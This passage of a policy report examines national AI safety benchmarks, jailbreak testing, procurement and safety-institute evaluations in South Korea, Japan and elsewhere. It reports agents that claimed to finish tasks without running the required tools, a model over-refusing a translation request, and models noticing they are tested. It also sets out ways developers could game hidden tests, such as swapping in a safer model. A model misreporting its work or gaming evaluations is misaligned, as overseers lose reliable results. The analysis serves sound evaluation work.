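But agreement with human raters is an imperfect standard. In one case, a distressed girl wrote that she was having suicidal thoughts. The familiar-adult answer told her that going over bad thoughts was common in teenagers and not to worry too much, though it suggested a doctor if her sleeplessness continued. The stricter human rater gave this answer full marks for safety and for avoiding risk. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 3 out of 5 for both and criticized it for making light of a serious problem. Sugiyama doubted that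 fixing the faults Gemini listed would be enough to make a good answer, but Gemini's scores seem more accurate than those of the rater, who was not a specialist. Sugiyama's group now wants experts to help with the more difficult questions.

Kojima and colleagues, who run the jailbreak group, used in their attacks only questions from an English benchmark that several models consistently refused in Japanese translation. They rejected questions such as how to use cannabis, because the acceptable answer varies by country and a model might answer them without a jailbreak. They wrote 56 attack patterns, some of which exploit Japanese spelling or politeness. Their score also reflects how specific and convincing an answer is, so an attack gets no points for a vague reply.

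Leaving out questions on which countries differ should give clean measurements of whether Japanese phrasing defeats a guardrail. But it also removes much of what a local test could add, because those are the questions a foreign developer is most likely to get wrong. Japan needs the other groups to cover them.

### Kakao takes a test it helped to write

On 18 August 2026, Kakao announced that two of its small models had beaten foreign rivals on AssurAI. Kim Hyun-ah gives the overall scores, out of 1, in *Kakao’s Lightweight Language Model ‘Kanana-2’ Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment* (2026).

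| Size of Kakao's model | Kanana-2 | Google's Gemma | Alibaba's Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Kakao had helped build the benchmark, ran the test on its own platform, regrouped the 35 risks into five and chose the rival models. Neither Kim Hyun-ah nor Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation* gives the versions of Gemma and Qwen or explains how Kakao calculated the scores. Kakao had released the models three weeks earlier with a description, *kanana-2-1.3b-base* (2026), that gave no safety scores. It compared the models with Qwen on knowledge, mathematics and coding, and Kanana scored lower than Qwen on several tests.

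Kakao knew AssurAI's questions before anyone outside the project did, and had seen how its own models failed on them. A company in that position may improve its model in the areas covered without copying a question. The improvement could be real, but the model would look better on AssurAI than on an equally good Korean test that Kakao had never seen. None of this shows that Kakao cheated, and because AssurAI is public, Google and Alibaba could have trained on it too.

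KT is in a similar position. It drew up its own list of risks after studying South Korea's AI law, and *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that KT's model was safer than a Llama model of similar size on a test based on that list. KT left its own models out of the KSAFE-MM ranking, which is better, but it still ranked its competitors. The evidence about Kakao's models does not come only from Kakao, because the South Korean government tested an earlier one in December 2025, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025).

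### Is 0.70 better than 0.68?

A gap of two points could be luck, because a different set of questions would have produced slightly different scores. Suppose that each question is independent of the others and that a model either passes or fails it. If each model answers *n* questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.68 × 0.32) ÷ *n*] = √(0.4276 ÷ *n*)

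The gap of 0.02 exceeds the usual 95% margin only if it is larger than 1.96 times its standard error. That requires *n* > 0.4276 × (1.96 ÷ 0.02)², or about 4,100 questions per model.

Kakao used AssurAI's 9,560 text items, which would give a margin of about 1.3 points. Under these assumptions, then, Kanana's lead over Gemma is probably not luck. The assumptions are wrong in several ways, though, and the errors do not all point in the same direction:

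- The published scores are rounded. The real gap could be as small as one point, and confirming that would take about 16,400 questions, more than AssurAI has.
- AssurAI's judge grades answers from 1 to 5. If Kakao kept those grades and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, a score of 0.70 would mean an average grade of 3.8. Grades usually vary less than passes and failures with the same average, so fewer questions would do.
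- Both models answered the same questions, so Kakao can compare them question by question. If only one of the two passed on 20% of the questions, and they agreed on the rest, about 1,900 questions would be enough.
- Many questions probably resemble one another, since crowd workers wrote them from the same examples. Similar questions provide less information than independent ones.

If similar questions come in groups of *m* and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, *n* questions give about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. In KSAFE-MM, each original question and its ten jailbreaks form a group of 11. With a correlation of 0.3, the 12,485 Korea-specific items would be equivalent to about 3,100 independent ones. Kakao's lead would fall within the simple margin of error if AssurAI's 9,560 questions were equivalent to fewer than 4,100 independent ones, which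 is quite possible.

Adding more questions would not correct a judge's bias. If the judge scores Kakao's style of refusal higher than Google's, it will keep doing so however many questions are added. Kim and colleagues moved their average by 17 points just by changing how they combined two judges' results. The models' ranking mostly stayed the same, but a two-point lead could disappear with such a change. Kakao could settle much of this by publishing its answers and letting others grade them with different judges.

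Kakao plans to run safety tests before every public release, so it will also have to compare new versions of its models with old ones. Han, Jung and Lee warn in *SURE* that an update can raise the overall score while bringing back failures that an earlier version had fixed. They propose keeping the questions fixed, naming the judge in advance and counting the changes question by question.

### Hiding the questions

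Sekine told JAI-Trust's first public meeting that judging one's own model is difficult or dishonest. The project addresses this by having a community write the test and by keeping developers from seeing which questions count. JAI-Trust's evaluation platform group (2026), led by Tetsuro Takahashi of Kagoshima University, compared four ways of connecting a model to the test.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main drawbacks |
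|---|---|---|
| Publish the questions and the testing program | Anyone can check the method | Developers can train on the questions, and nobody collects the results |
| Have developers upload the model to the test server | Models are easy to compare | The server needs a lot of computing power, and models available only online are excluded |
| Connect the test server to a model that the developer runs | The testers control the process | The developer has to set up a server and can see the questions |
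| Give developers a program that fetches questions and sends back answers | The testers collect results and can keep the test data secret | Outsiders cannot easily check the method |

Britain's AI Security Institute uses the first arrangement for its testing software, Inspect, while the platform group chose the fourth. A developer starts the program on its own computer. The program receives one question at a time, passes it to the model and returns the answer to the server, which grades it. Some questions are dummies that do not count. At the end the developer gets an overall result but no grades for single answers, so it cannot easily work out which answers score well. By May 2026 a prototype had tested two small models, using questions from the existing AnswerCarefully dataset.

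This makes cheating harder but not impossible. Every question still passes through the developer's computer, so the developer could save them all and train on them without knowing which were dummies. The server also receives only text, so a developer could send it answers from a safer model, or put a strict guard model in front for the day of the test. Uploading the weights would prevent this, but few companies with closed models would agree to it.

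Keeping test questions secret also protects the testers from criticism. If AssurAI's questions had been secret, outsiders could not have noticed how few of them concern voting. The platform group lists the choice between transparency and fairness as unresolved. It could preserve some outside scrutiny by letting independent reviewers read the questions in confidence and by publishing old questions as it replaces them.

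The group is also unsure whether to publish results by name, since a ranking might advertise one company and harm another. It may publish only the spread of scores. Developers could then see where they stand, but town hall staff choosing a chatbot would learn nothing about the models on offer, even though the group lists such users among the platform's intended users.

Two companies that build language models, NTT and SB Intuitions, supply leaders for the community's groups, and Sekine works for both the safety institute and the research centre that makes LLM-jp. Sekine describes the aim as setting standards from the developers' point of view, with "All Japan" as one team. Because so many rivals take part, no single company can easily skew the test towards its own model. But they could all overlook the same problems, or want Japanese models to do well.

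### Local knowledge and the official line

The people who write a national test also decide which opinions count as harmful. For example, KSAFE-MM's sample topics under "Political and Religious Neutrality" include translating, spreading and supporting "Japanese far-right claims that Dokdo belongs to Japan". Dokdo is a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims as Takeshima. The Japanese government makes this claim too, not just the far right, so a model that treats it as extremist favours South Korea's side of the dispute.

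Kim and colleagues object to models avoiding the subject altogether. One model refused a request to translate remarks about Dokdo into Japanese and explain why they had caused controversy, warning that a translation might lead to international conflict. The researchers call this over-refusal. Yet their list of sensitive topics includes translating claims about Dokdo. The difference presumably depends on whether the user wants to understand the claim or promote it, which is hard for a judge to tell from a single request.

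The grading rules reduce the risk somewhat, because they allow a judge to pass an answer that only explains or describes, and to fail one that supports a harmful act. A model could therefore report both governments' claims and pass. The risk is greater when a developer trains a model to get high scores, because the safest way to score well may be to repeat the Korean position or say nothing.

A Japanese team using the same method could produce the opposite topic, about supporting Korean claims to Takeshima. A model that endorsed either country's claim would then fail one of the tests, while a model that explained who controls the islets, what each side argues and where they disagree should pass both. Test writers could swap the countries in a question and see whether the same kind of answer still passes, because a question that fails this check measures national loyalty.

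The May 18 question passes this check easily. Whether North Korea took part in the uprising is a matter of evidence, which a Japanese or American historian can examine as well as a Korean one. Jeonse fraud also passes easily, because cheating a tenant is wrong whoever governs the country. Most of the local content in these benchmarks seems to be like this, and it would be a pity to lose it because of a few questions about islands.

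When norms differ between countries, test writers can at least show where the norms come from. NII LLMC's *Other Datasets* describes a Japanese dataset on social bias in which each source case lists the legal provisions violated. A foreign developer can look up the law and disagree with it, which is harder to do with a rule that a model derived from forum posts. But law is not neutral either, since a parliament can write a territorial claim into it.

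The prospect of state funding may also push test writers towards the government's views. In an informal planning note, one member of JAI-Trust's platform group asked whether the platform might specialise in protecting Japanese culture and thought, and whether a stance of "protecting Japan" would make state support easier to get. The idea does not appear among the requirements the group later presented. Such a stance probably would make funding easier to get, but a test with that purpose could give a model high marks for agreeing with the government that funded both the model and the test.

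## Laws, guidelines and public purchasing

If a safety test shows that a national model helps landlords write dishonest contracts, its developer may fix the fault or may decide that the work is not worth the cost. Whether anyone can force the developer to act depends on governance. Here, governance means the duties of those who build and deploy a national model, and the powers of those who enforce those duties. Some governments put these duties into law, and others only recommend them. A government that buys AI can also write them into its contracts.

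### Five sets of rules

| Place and instrument | Who has duties | Main duties | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026 | Companies that develop AI or offer it in their services | Tell users about AI output, and manage risks in sensitive uses and very large models | 30 million won (about $22,000) |
| European Union: AI Act, with duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 | Companies that put such models on the EU market | Document the model, follow copyright law and summarise the training data | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
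| China: interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | Complete a security assessment and file with the authorities | Fines under other laws, or suspension of the service |
| Japan: AI Act of 2025 | Mainly the government itself | Promote AI; companies must cooperate with government policy | None |
| India: AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Nobody, in law | Companies should assess risks, publish reports and handle complaints | None of their own |

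South Korea's Act has separate rules for generative AI, for "high-performance" models and for "high-impact" uses such as medical care, hiring and loans. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists the duties for high-impact AI. A company must be able to explain the system's results and summarise its training data. It also needs a plan to protect users, a way for people to intervene, and records of its safety work. It must "make efforts" to assess the effects on fundamental rights before putting the AI into a product. The Act uses public purchasing to encourage this assessment by requiring state bodies to give preference to high-impact products whose makers have done it.

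The rules for high-performance AI require developers to manage risks throughout a model's life. They apply to models that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, which is more than the teams in South Korea's national contest can easily reach. Each team has about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for half a year. A B200 can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second at the precision often used for training, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. Half a year is about 15.8 million seconds, so the most a team could do is roughly

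1,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 15.8 million ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵

This is about a seventh of the threshold, even if the team spends the whole period training one model. The models that the science ministry promotes most heavily are therefore probably exempt from the duties it wrote for the most advanced ones. The ministry's new programme, with 10,000 Nvidia chips, could cross the threshold in just over four months if its chips are as fast. A smaller model can still fall under the high-impact rules when a hospital or bank uses it, and a very large one could fall under both sets of rules, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out.

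For now, the ministry is barely enforcing any of this. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that it refused calls to suspend the duties but agreed to pause fines. The pause also covers investigations and will last at least a year. The US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry will make exceptions only for serious harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. Even after the pause, officials will prefer corrective orders to fines. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* gives the cap on fines as 30 million won. That is less than a tenth of the new programme's budget per Nvidia chip, which works out at 390 million won.

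*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the ministry neutralised the law by postponing its consequences and narrowing its reach. It also notes that the government renamed the central oversight body, the National AI Committee, as the National AI *Strategy* Committee. The grace period cannot end before January 2027, so it is too early to know how strict the ministry will be. But the fine alone would give a company little reason to comply, so enforcement will have to rely mainly on the corrective orders.

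### Europe's open-source exception and China's pass marks

The EU's duties apply to a national model from outside the EU once its developer puts it on the European market. The developer must prepare technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, though developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act concerned other rules, mainly those for high-risk uses.

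Open-source developers do not have to provide the first two items if they let anyone use, study, change and share the model, and publish its weights and information on its design and use. The rationale is that outsiders can examine such a model for themselves. As with the Czech exemption for DeepSeek, this argument is more convincing for where data goes than for hidden behaviour. Developers must still publish the summary of training content, which helps more with hidden behaviour.

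The exception does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Developers of those models must test them with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations as six times the parameters times the training tokens. The largest version of Switzerland's Apertus has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it took about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. A Korean team that used all its chips could exceed the threshold. It would then have to do this testing to offer its model in the EU, though Korean law would not require it.

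China is the only one of the five to set ordinary chatbots a test with numerical pass marks. Under technical requirements issued in 2024 and since turned into a national standard, a company had to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of questions it was supposed to answer. The last requirement is a sensible guard against over-refusal, which no other law in the table addresses. But the first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", so a model can fail by criticising the state. A foreign buyer who learns that a Chinese model passed would therefore not know how much of its score reflects safety rather than compliance with political rules.

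The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. A company that only publishes weights for foreigners to download, or uses a model internally, does not need to file.

### Rules without penalties

Japan's parliament passed its AI Act in May 2025 to promote AI. The Act set up a headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to adopt a basic plan. Officials can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and offer guidance, but they cannot fine anyone under the Act. Privacy, copyright and other laws still apply.

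India's guidelines recommend graded accountability, under which a company's responsibility depends on its role, the risk and the care it took. For example, a developer that trained a farming model would be responsible for different failures from the company that put it in an app. The guidelines also encourage companies to publish transparency reports on possible harm to people in India, or to give regulators the sensitive parts in confidence. The framework does not require these reports. In September 2025, Business Standard reported that the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said it would be a "guiding principle" for companies. India made one duty binding in February 2026 by amending its internet rules to require labels on synthetic images, video and sound.

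A voluntary report can still be useful, since buyers and journalists can ask why a company has not published one. Governments are among the largest buyers, and they can refuse to pay until they receive the report.

### Japan's call for domestic models

Japan's government has made the most systematic attempt to use its purchasing this way. Its Digital Agency, which is responsible for government computing, runs GENAI, a platform that gives about 180,000 civil servants access to AI. GENAI and related projects received 4.4 billion yen, a little under $30 million, in a supplementary budget. The cabinet expects careful government purchasing and use of AI to help make AI reliable and transparent throughout Japanese society, according to its December 2025 AI plan, as quoted in the Digital Agency's May 2026 overview.

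GENAI's chat tool has so far run on American models, Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's Nova. On 2 December 2025 the Digital Agency invited Japanese companies and research institutes to offer their own models by the end of January 2026. The digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, said that keeping the public's trust in government required models that fit the Japanese language and respect Japanese culture and values. The conditions appear in the agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026).

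| Subject | What applicants had to provide | Limits of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Benchmark comparisons with leading foreign models, including several measures of false statements, bias and harmful content | The agency called independent tests desirable but did not insist on them |
| Provenance | An account of how they developed the model in Japan, and whether they started from scratch or from another model | Starting from another model did not disqualify them |
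| Training data | An explanation of how they collected it, kept out pirated works and obeyed copyright and privacy law | They did not have to publish the data |
| Confidentiality | Proof that the model could run on the government's cloud and handle moderately sensitive documents | This protects the documents but does not make the answers correct |
| Results | Consent for the agency to publish part of its findings | The agency can choose which part |

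Applicants also had to supply their models free of charge until the end of March 2027, when Japan's 2026 fiscal year closes. Small developers may find that hard, and an unpaid supplier has less to lose by ignoring complaints. The agency's influence comes mostly from the prospect of a paid contract later.

Sekiguchi (2026) observed in *Japan government AI trial puts vendor know-how safeguards in focus* that a model's development history and the legality of its training data had become part of the purchasing process. The companies explained these things to the Digital Agency because they wanted it as a customer, although no Japanese AI law would have required them to.

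The agency announced its selection on 6 March 2026. A press release from Customer Cloud (2026), one of the winners, lists seven models. One of them, Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP-70B, comes from the telecommunications company KDDI and its partner ELYZA and, as its name indicates, is based on Meta's Llama 3.1. South Korea's contest would have excluded it. Japan's more lenient rule gives applicants less reason to hide borrowed weights.

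By the end of May, only NTT Data, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks had signed contracts. Customer Cloud and the KDDI partnership had not. SoftBank's model had also changed, from Sarashina2 mini on the March list to Sarashina3 mini in the contract. Developers often replace their models, so a buyer who tests one version and signs a contract for the next needs to test again.

### Fifty questions

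As part of the selection, the Digital Agency itself tested each model in an online session. Officials showed the company 50 questions it had not seen, watched the model answer and kept the results. Each company got a different random set of questions and promised to keep them secret.

The published examples cover eight areas. One example is a request for the main points of a 2018 "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty", which does not exist, and tests whether the model makes them up. Two others are questions about which nationality is most likely to become lazy and how to obtain cannabis safely.

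Withholding the questions until the session is a simple way to prevent a company from training its model on them, but the company could still add extra filters for the day. Fifty questions is also a small sample. A model that answered all of them acceptably could still fail on up to about 6% of similar questions, at the usual 95% confidence. If the questions were spread evenly, there were only about six on each area, and a model that answered all six safety questions acceptably could still fail on up to 39% of similar ones. The test could catch a very bad model, but it could not show that a model was safe or reliably rank two good models that had answered different questions.

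The eighth area covers Japanese values, history and "the government's official views". The published example, about the importance of the Meiji Restoration of 1868, is harmless. Civil servants need to know the official position when they draft a minister's answer to parliament, so the agency can reasonably check that a model can state it accurately. It would be a problem if developers trained the model to present that position as the truth and then sold the same version to schools and newspapers. The agency could reduce this risk by asking for the official view and the main objections to it in the same question.

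### From trials to paid contracts

In July the agency announced that it would run three of the five models, from NTT Data, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks, on SAKURA Cloud. This is the only domestically developed service among the government's approved clouds, according to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*. The agency planned to have the system ready in August and to hold several rounds of tests from September to November. Civil servants would see answers from different, unnamed models and pick the answer they preferred.

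Hiding the names is a strength, since Motif complained that brands had influenced the public testers in South Korea. But people can prefer a wrong answer. Suppose a civil servant asks whether a rule applies to part-time workers, and one model gives a fluent, confident answer that is out of date while another gives a clumsy one that is right. Unless they already knew the rule, they might well pick the first. eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026) points out that preferences cannot establish which model is most accurate or economical, and that the agency had not published the number of comparisons, the mix of tasks or its method for measuring errors. Preference tests also reveal almost nothing about how well models resist jailbreaks, because civil servants seldom attempt them at work.

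The agency planned to give the companies feedback and publish a summary of the results in winter 2026. It would invite bids for paid contracts in November and start paying for the best models in fiscal 2027, which begins in April. The evaluation was due to run until March 2027, so bidding would open before it ended.

As of 2 December 2026, the latest announcement listed on the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI* page was dated 30 October. The list included neither results for the domestic models nor the November invitation. 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026) describes a survey of 6,439 civil servants that the agency had published. Of those who used GENAI at least once a week, 71.7% were satisfied, and the agency estimated that it saved about 1.83 hours per person per week. These results are encouraging for the platform but are not evidence for Japanese models,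 since most users would have been using American ones.

In October the agency also published safety rules for GENAI when it began letting civil servants build AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own (春夏冬, 2026, *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表*). An expert panel on government purchasing first met the same month, with AI governance on its agenda, and plans an interim report by March 2027.

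Some of the models are already being tested for public use. The communications ministry (MIC) picked four local trials from 16 applications in June, according to its *Results of the Public Solicitation for Demonstration Project Operators* (2026). One is testing Preferred Networks' PLaMo in five municipalities, and another uses NTT's tsuzumi 2 to support services for residents. The programme's title calls the technology "Trustworthy AI", which is rather premature while it is still being tested.

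### Testing for American agencies

The United States has involved its safety institute, CAISI, more directly in government purchasing. In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government. The agreement concerns USAi, a platform where agencies can try AI models before deciding what to buy. MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* reports that CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks and carry out practical tests. It will also help write guidelines for assessing a system before use and build tools for measuring how well it works afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026).

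Testing after purchase is the most valuable part, because companies update their models and agencies find new uses for them. In Japan, the Digital Agency wrote and ran the selection test itself, so a team of professional testers would be an improvement there too. But the announcements set no pass mark and do not bar an agency from buying a model that does badly. GSA said its goal was to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely. If speed and security conflict, it seems that each agency will, for now, have to decide which matters more.

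### One government in several roles

South Korea's science ministry writes and enforces the detailed rules under the AI Basic Act. It also runs the national contest, and in August it chose three teams to receive more Nvidia chips, Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reports. The ministry promotes the results as well. In May, according to Digital Today, it announced that it was bringing models from Upstage, LG AI Research and Naver into public administration, for work ranging from care for elderly people living alone to reviewing research budgets. Upstage's model will organise project documents and spending details for the national research budget.

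The ministry therefore funds Upstage, uses its model to help distribute public money and would have to investigate the company if the model broke the law. A regulator with no other role could open a case if it found a serious fault. This ministry would also have to explain why it had adopted the model and find a replacement for the budget review, and opening a case might damage one of the few Korean companies with a chance of catching up with foreign rivals. These pressures could lead even honest officials to ask for another round of tests or class the fault as minor.

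Japan divides the work among more bodies, but they all answer to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who told ministers in December 2025 to use GENAI to show the public the value of trustworthy AI. It would therefore be awkward for the Digital Agency to report a year later that the Japanese models were not good enough.

Some of Japan's suppliers also have several roles. NTT Data has the contract to develop GENAI's underlying system and supplies one of the models on trial. Preferred Networks has developed newer models jointly with NICT, a state research institute, and has built a commercial version on them. So the government may later have to judge a bid that rests partly on its own research. Neither arrangement is evidence that anyone has biased the trials, and hiding the models' names should help prevent bias. Still, it would be wise for someone other than NTT Data to control how the system assigns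 the comparisons and records the votes.

A government can reduce these conflicts by giving enforcement to a body that neither funds nor buys models. Setting up such a regulator takes time and scarce experts, and the new regulator would know less about the models than the ministry does. The independence of the safety institutes raises similar difficulties.

### What a buyer can do that a regulator cannot

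The best defence of these mixed roles is that a buyer has leverage that a regulator lacks. Before signing, a buyer can ask for almost anything, while a regulator needs evidence that a company broke a legal duty and must follow a procedure that may last for years. In its September 2026 presentation, for example, the Digital Agency commits to contracts that bar suppliers from training their models on what civil servants type or receive. It also keeps the processing inside Japan. These terms can bind Anthropic and Amazon as well as Japanese companies.

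Losing a government contract can also cost a developer more than a fine. A Korean company that risks a penalty of 30 million won might lose a contract worth far more. In Japan, where the AI Act has no fines, losing the government's business may be the only financial penalty a developer faces for a fault that breaks no other law. A large buyer also learns of problems early, because 180,000 civil servants will run into more of them than a small team of inspectors.

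All of this works only if the government is willing to drop a supplier. One of the Digital Agency's declared aims is to create "steady demand for domestic AI", and a supplier sure of that demand has little reason to fear losing it. But the agency's September presentation makes performance the basis for choosing models, Japanese or foreign, and describes plans to let the government switch if a supplier fails or withdraws. If the agency keeps to this, its threat to leave a bad supplier will be believable. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) treats buying, building and mixtures of the two as choices that a government can make separately for each use. For example, a ministry might insist on a domestic model for confidential files, where control matters most, and use the most accurate model for translating public documents.

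Contracts also protect mainly the people who sign them. A ban on training with civil servants' text does not protect a student who uses the same model through a commercial app. Faults that the developer fixes in the government's version at its request may remain in the public version unless the contract requires the developer to correct both.

A government can use its leverage for bad ends as well. In July 2025 an American executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its definitions of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order lets the government of the day decide what counts as impartial, though supporters can argue that civil servants need impartial tools. A company may not want to maintain a separate version for the government, so the government's preferences could affect the answers everyone gets. A law with the same effect would need a vote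 in the legislature and would be easier to challenge in court than a buyer's preferences.

### When a purchase is a reason for trust

Japan hopes that its own use of AI will encourage others to trust it. How far it should depends on how likely the government would have been to reject a bad model. Suppose that half of the models on offer are good enough for a town hall. A strict buyer accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. A town that knows only that this buyer chose a model can put the chance that it is good at

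0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

Now suppose the buyer mainly wants to support domestic industry, and accepts 95% of the good models and 80% of the bad ones. The chance that a purchased model is good then rises only from 50% to about 54%, so the town learns almost nothing from the purchase.

Outsiders cannot see these acceptance rates, but they can look for signs of them. Instead of a general summary, the Digital Agency could publish each model's error rates next to those of Claude and Nova, and say which models it rejected and why. The companies have already agreed to let it publish part of the results. Naming a rejected domestic model would embarrass its developer, and perhaps the ministers who had praised Japanese AI, but it would also give a town hall in Hyogo or a ministry in Jakarta much better reason to rely on the models the agency bought.

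## How a national institute assesses a model

If a town hall learns little from what its government buys, it could look for test results from a national AI safety institute. Institutes test models in roughly the same order, from choosing the risks to reporting the results. They differ more in how much of a model they can examine, how many testers they have, and what they publish.

### Choosing the risks

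The Korean institute focuses on risks that it thinks need managing at national level, and takes its examples from international discussions. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples. A model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (Jeong [정], 2026) adds cyber-attacks and the behaviour of AI agents.

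Japan's institute defines AI safety more broadly, to include fairness, privacy and transparency, according to AISI Japan's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026). Its testing software also includes questions about record-keeping, such as whether a developer records where its data came from. The answers might help a buyer, but they would not show whether the model can write malicious software.

One reason to keep the list narrow is that the gravest harms also reach people who never chose to use AI, such as patients whose hospital is hacked. The Korean institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, made a similar point in Kim Dong-won's interview *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026). He also argued that citizens need somewhere to take their new worries about AI. A tenant cheated by someone using a chatbot, for example, would need such a place, and tests for biological weapons would not help that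 tenant.

Once testers have chosen a risk, they have to turn it into a question they can test. For cybersecurity, they might ask whether the model can take over a small company's network with ordinary hacking tools and no human help. "Is this model dangerous for cybersecurity?" is too vague. In February 2026, according to AISI Japan, the international network of institutes agreed that an evaluation needs a clear purpose.

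### What each kind of access reveals

Testers may use the public service, run the model's weights on their own machines, or work with a version whose safeguards the developer has switched off.

| Access | What testers can find out | What they cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | How the finished product, including its filters, treats an ordinary user | What the model could do for someone who got past the guardrails |
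| Weights | How the model behaves without filters or after further training, and what happens in its internal calculations | How well the official service's filters, account checks and monitoring work |
| Version with safeguards off | What the model can do when it does not refuse | How hard it is to get past the public version's guardrails |

Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks with its safeguards off, while the public version completes 5 because it refuses most of the others. Skilled testers then find a jailbreak that raises the public version's score to 50. The safeguards evidently stop casual users but not experts. An institute that had access only to the public version and found no jailbreak would have seen a score of 5 and might have concluded that the model was bad at hacking.

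When a model's weights are open, an institute's staff can remove its refusals without the developer's help, but they need powerful computers. Citing figures obtained by a member of parliament, Kim Dong-won (김, 2026) reports in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* that the Korean institute has five servers with AI chips, two of them rented from a commercial cloud. The member's office doubted that these servers were enough to properly test models with a trillion parameters.

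A rough calculation supports the office. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes. If each server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total, the institute would need four of its five servers to load one copy of the model. At least one of the four would be rented, which is awkward for a model with its safeguards removed. Compressing the weights to one byte each would let the model fit on two servers, but might slightly change how it behaves.

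With a closed model, testers depend on the developer to prepare the special version and give them access to it. Testers also have to trust that this version is otherwise the same model the public will get. The company does not want its weights to leak, and the government may not want to send secret questions about weapons to a company's servers.

Testers also benefit from seeing the model's written reasoning, which public services often hide or summarise. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and a tester who can read the reasoning is more likely to notice when this affects the result.

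### From quick questions to a simulated break-in

Institutes usually run benchmarks first because they take little time and effort. Britain's institute publishes Inspect, its software for running them, and Japan's institute built its own tool partly on existing benchmarking software. A model that fails basic questions about computer networks probably cannot run an attack on one, so testers can save time for stronger models. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may answer questions about an attack correctly and still be unable to carry it out.

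Red teamers look for weaknesses that the fixed questions missed. A good record includes how much effort they needed as well as what they found. If experts needed two weeks to find a jailbreak that works on one question, the guardrails are much stronger than if a student found one in ten minutes that works on every question.

Agent tasks can reveal abilities that multiple-choice tests cannot. Testers give the model tools and a goal, and let it work through many steps in a closed environment. Before the release of one OpenAI model, Britain's institute tested it on a 32-stage attack against a simulated company network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a cybersecurity expert about 20 hours. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* reports that the model completed it in two of ten attempts.

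The result may overstate or understate what the model could do in a real attack. A simulated network may have no staff watching for intruders, so a real attack could be harder. But the model might have done better with clearer instructions, better tools or more computing time. A model that fails an agent task with the testers' set-up might therefore succeed for a criminal who has a better one.

Agents can also do harm while following ordinary instructions. In the first half of 2026, the Korean and Singaporean institutes tested whether agents leaked sensitive data while doing legitimate work. Lee Na-yeon (이나연, 2026) reports in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* that agents that were good at their tasks were often careless with data. Some claimed to have finished a task when they had not run the tools it required. Testers therefore have to check the record of what an agent did rather than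 rely on its own account.

### How sure the testers can be

Two successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 20%, but with so few attempts the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5% to 56%. The British testers would have needed about 250 attempts to measure a rate of 20% to within five percentage points, and that many could be very expensive when each involves many hours of expert-level work.

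For some decisions this hardly matters, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

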